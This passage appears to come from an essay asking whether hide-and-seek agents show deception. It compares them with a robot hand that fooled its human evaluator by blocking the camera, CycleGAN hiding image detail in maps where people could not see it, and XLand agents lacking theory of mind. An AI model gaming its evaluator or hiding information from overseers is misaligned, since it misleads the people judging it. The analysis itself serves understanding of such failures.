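In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using human judgement as the reward. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip in each pair that looked closer to success. Because the camera showed the scene from only one angle, the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Krakovna's list describes the hand as pretending to grasp the object "to trick the human evaluator", and Dharna and colleagues also call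 this deceptive.

The robot hand and the hiders both get a reward by putting something in an observer's line of sight. But the robot hand gets its reward only because the evaluator wrongly believes it is holding the object, while the hiders get theirs for being out of view, whatever the seekers believe.

The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge, so the evaluator could tell where the hand really was. This is close to a real version of the coordinates test. Better information was enough to defeat the robot's trick, but it would not help the seekers get into a sound shelter.

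*AI Finds A Way* also describes a case of hiding without an opponent in the ordinary sense. CycleGAN, an image-generating system, had to turn aerial photographs into maps and then turn the maps back into the original photographs. A map has too little detail for this, so the system learned to hide the missing detail in the map as a faint pattern that people could not see. A patch of roof that looked plain grey in the map could regain its original black dots in the reconstructed photograph. People looking at the map could not tell that it hid anything, whereas a shelter made of large boxes is in plain sight.

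Silver and colleagues come closest to predicting what happened in hide-and-seek, although they don't discuss the experiment. They write that an environment with other learning agents may call for "bluffing or information hiding", and that an agent may have to act partly at random so that others can't exploit it. A hider that relied on secrecy would need this randomness, because seekers would soon learn to check a favourite hiding place. Hiders in a secure shelter also hide information, but they don't need to bluff.

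The XLand agents provide a further reason not to treat skill at hide-and-seek as a sign of skill at manipulation. They could play hide-and-seek well without having trained on it, but they failed a hand-made task in which the agent had to get another player onto a particular floor. The other player wanted to stay near the agent, so the agent only had to walk there and let the player follow. Stooke and colleagues put the failure down to a lack of "theory-of-mind", the ability to reason about what others want and know.

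After about 30 minutes of extra training on an easy version of the task, the agent learned to consistently lead the other player to the right floor. This still wasn't deception, because the other player's goal was to be near the agent, and it achieved that goal. But the agent did have to use the other player's behaviour to reach its own goal, which hiders in a finished shelter never have to do.
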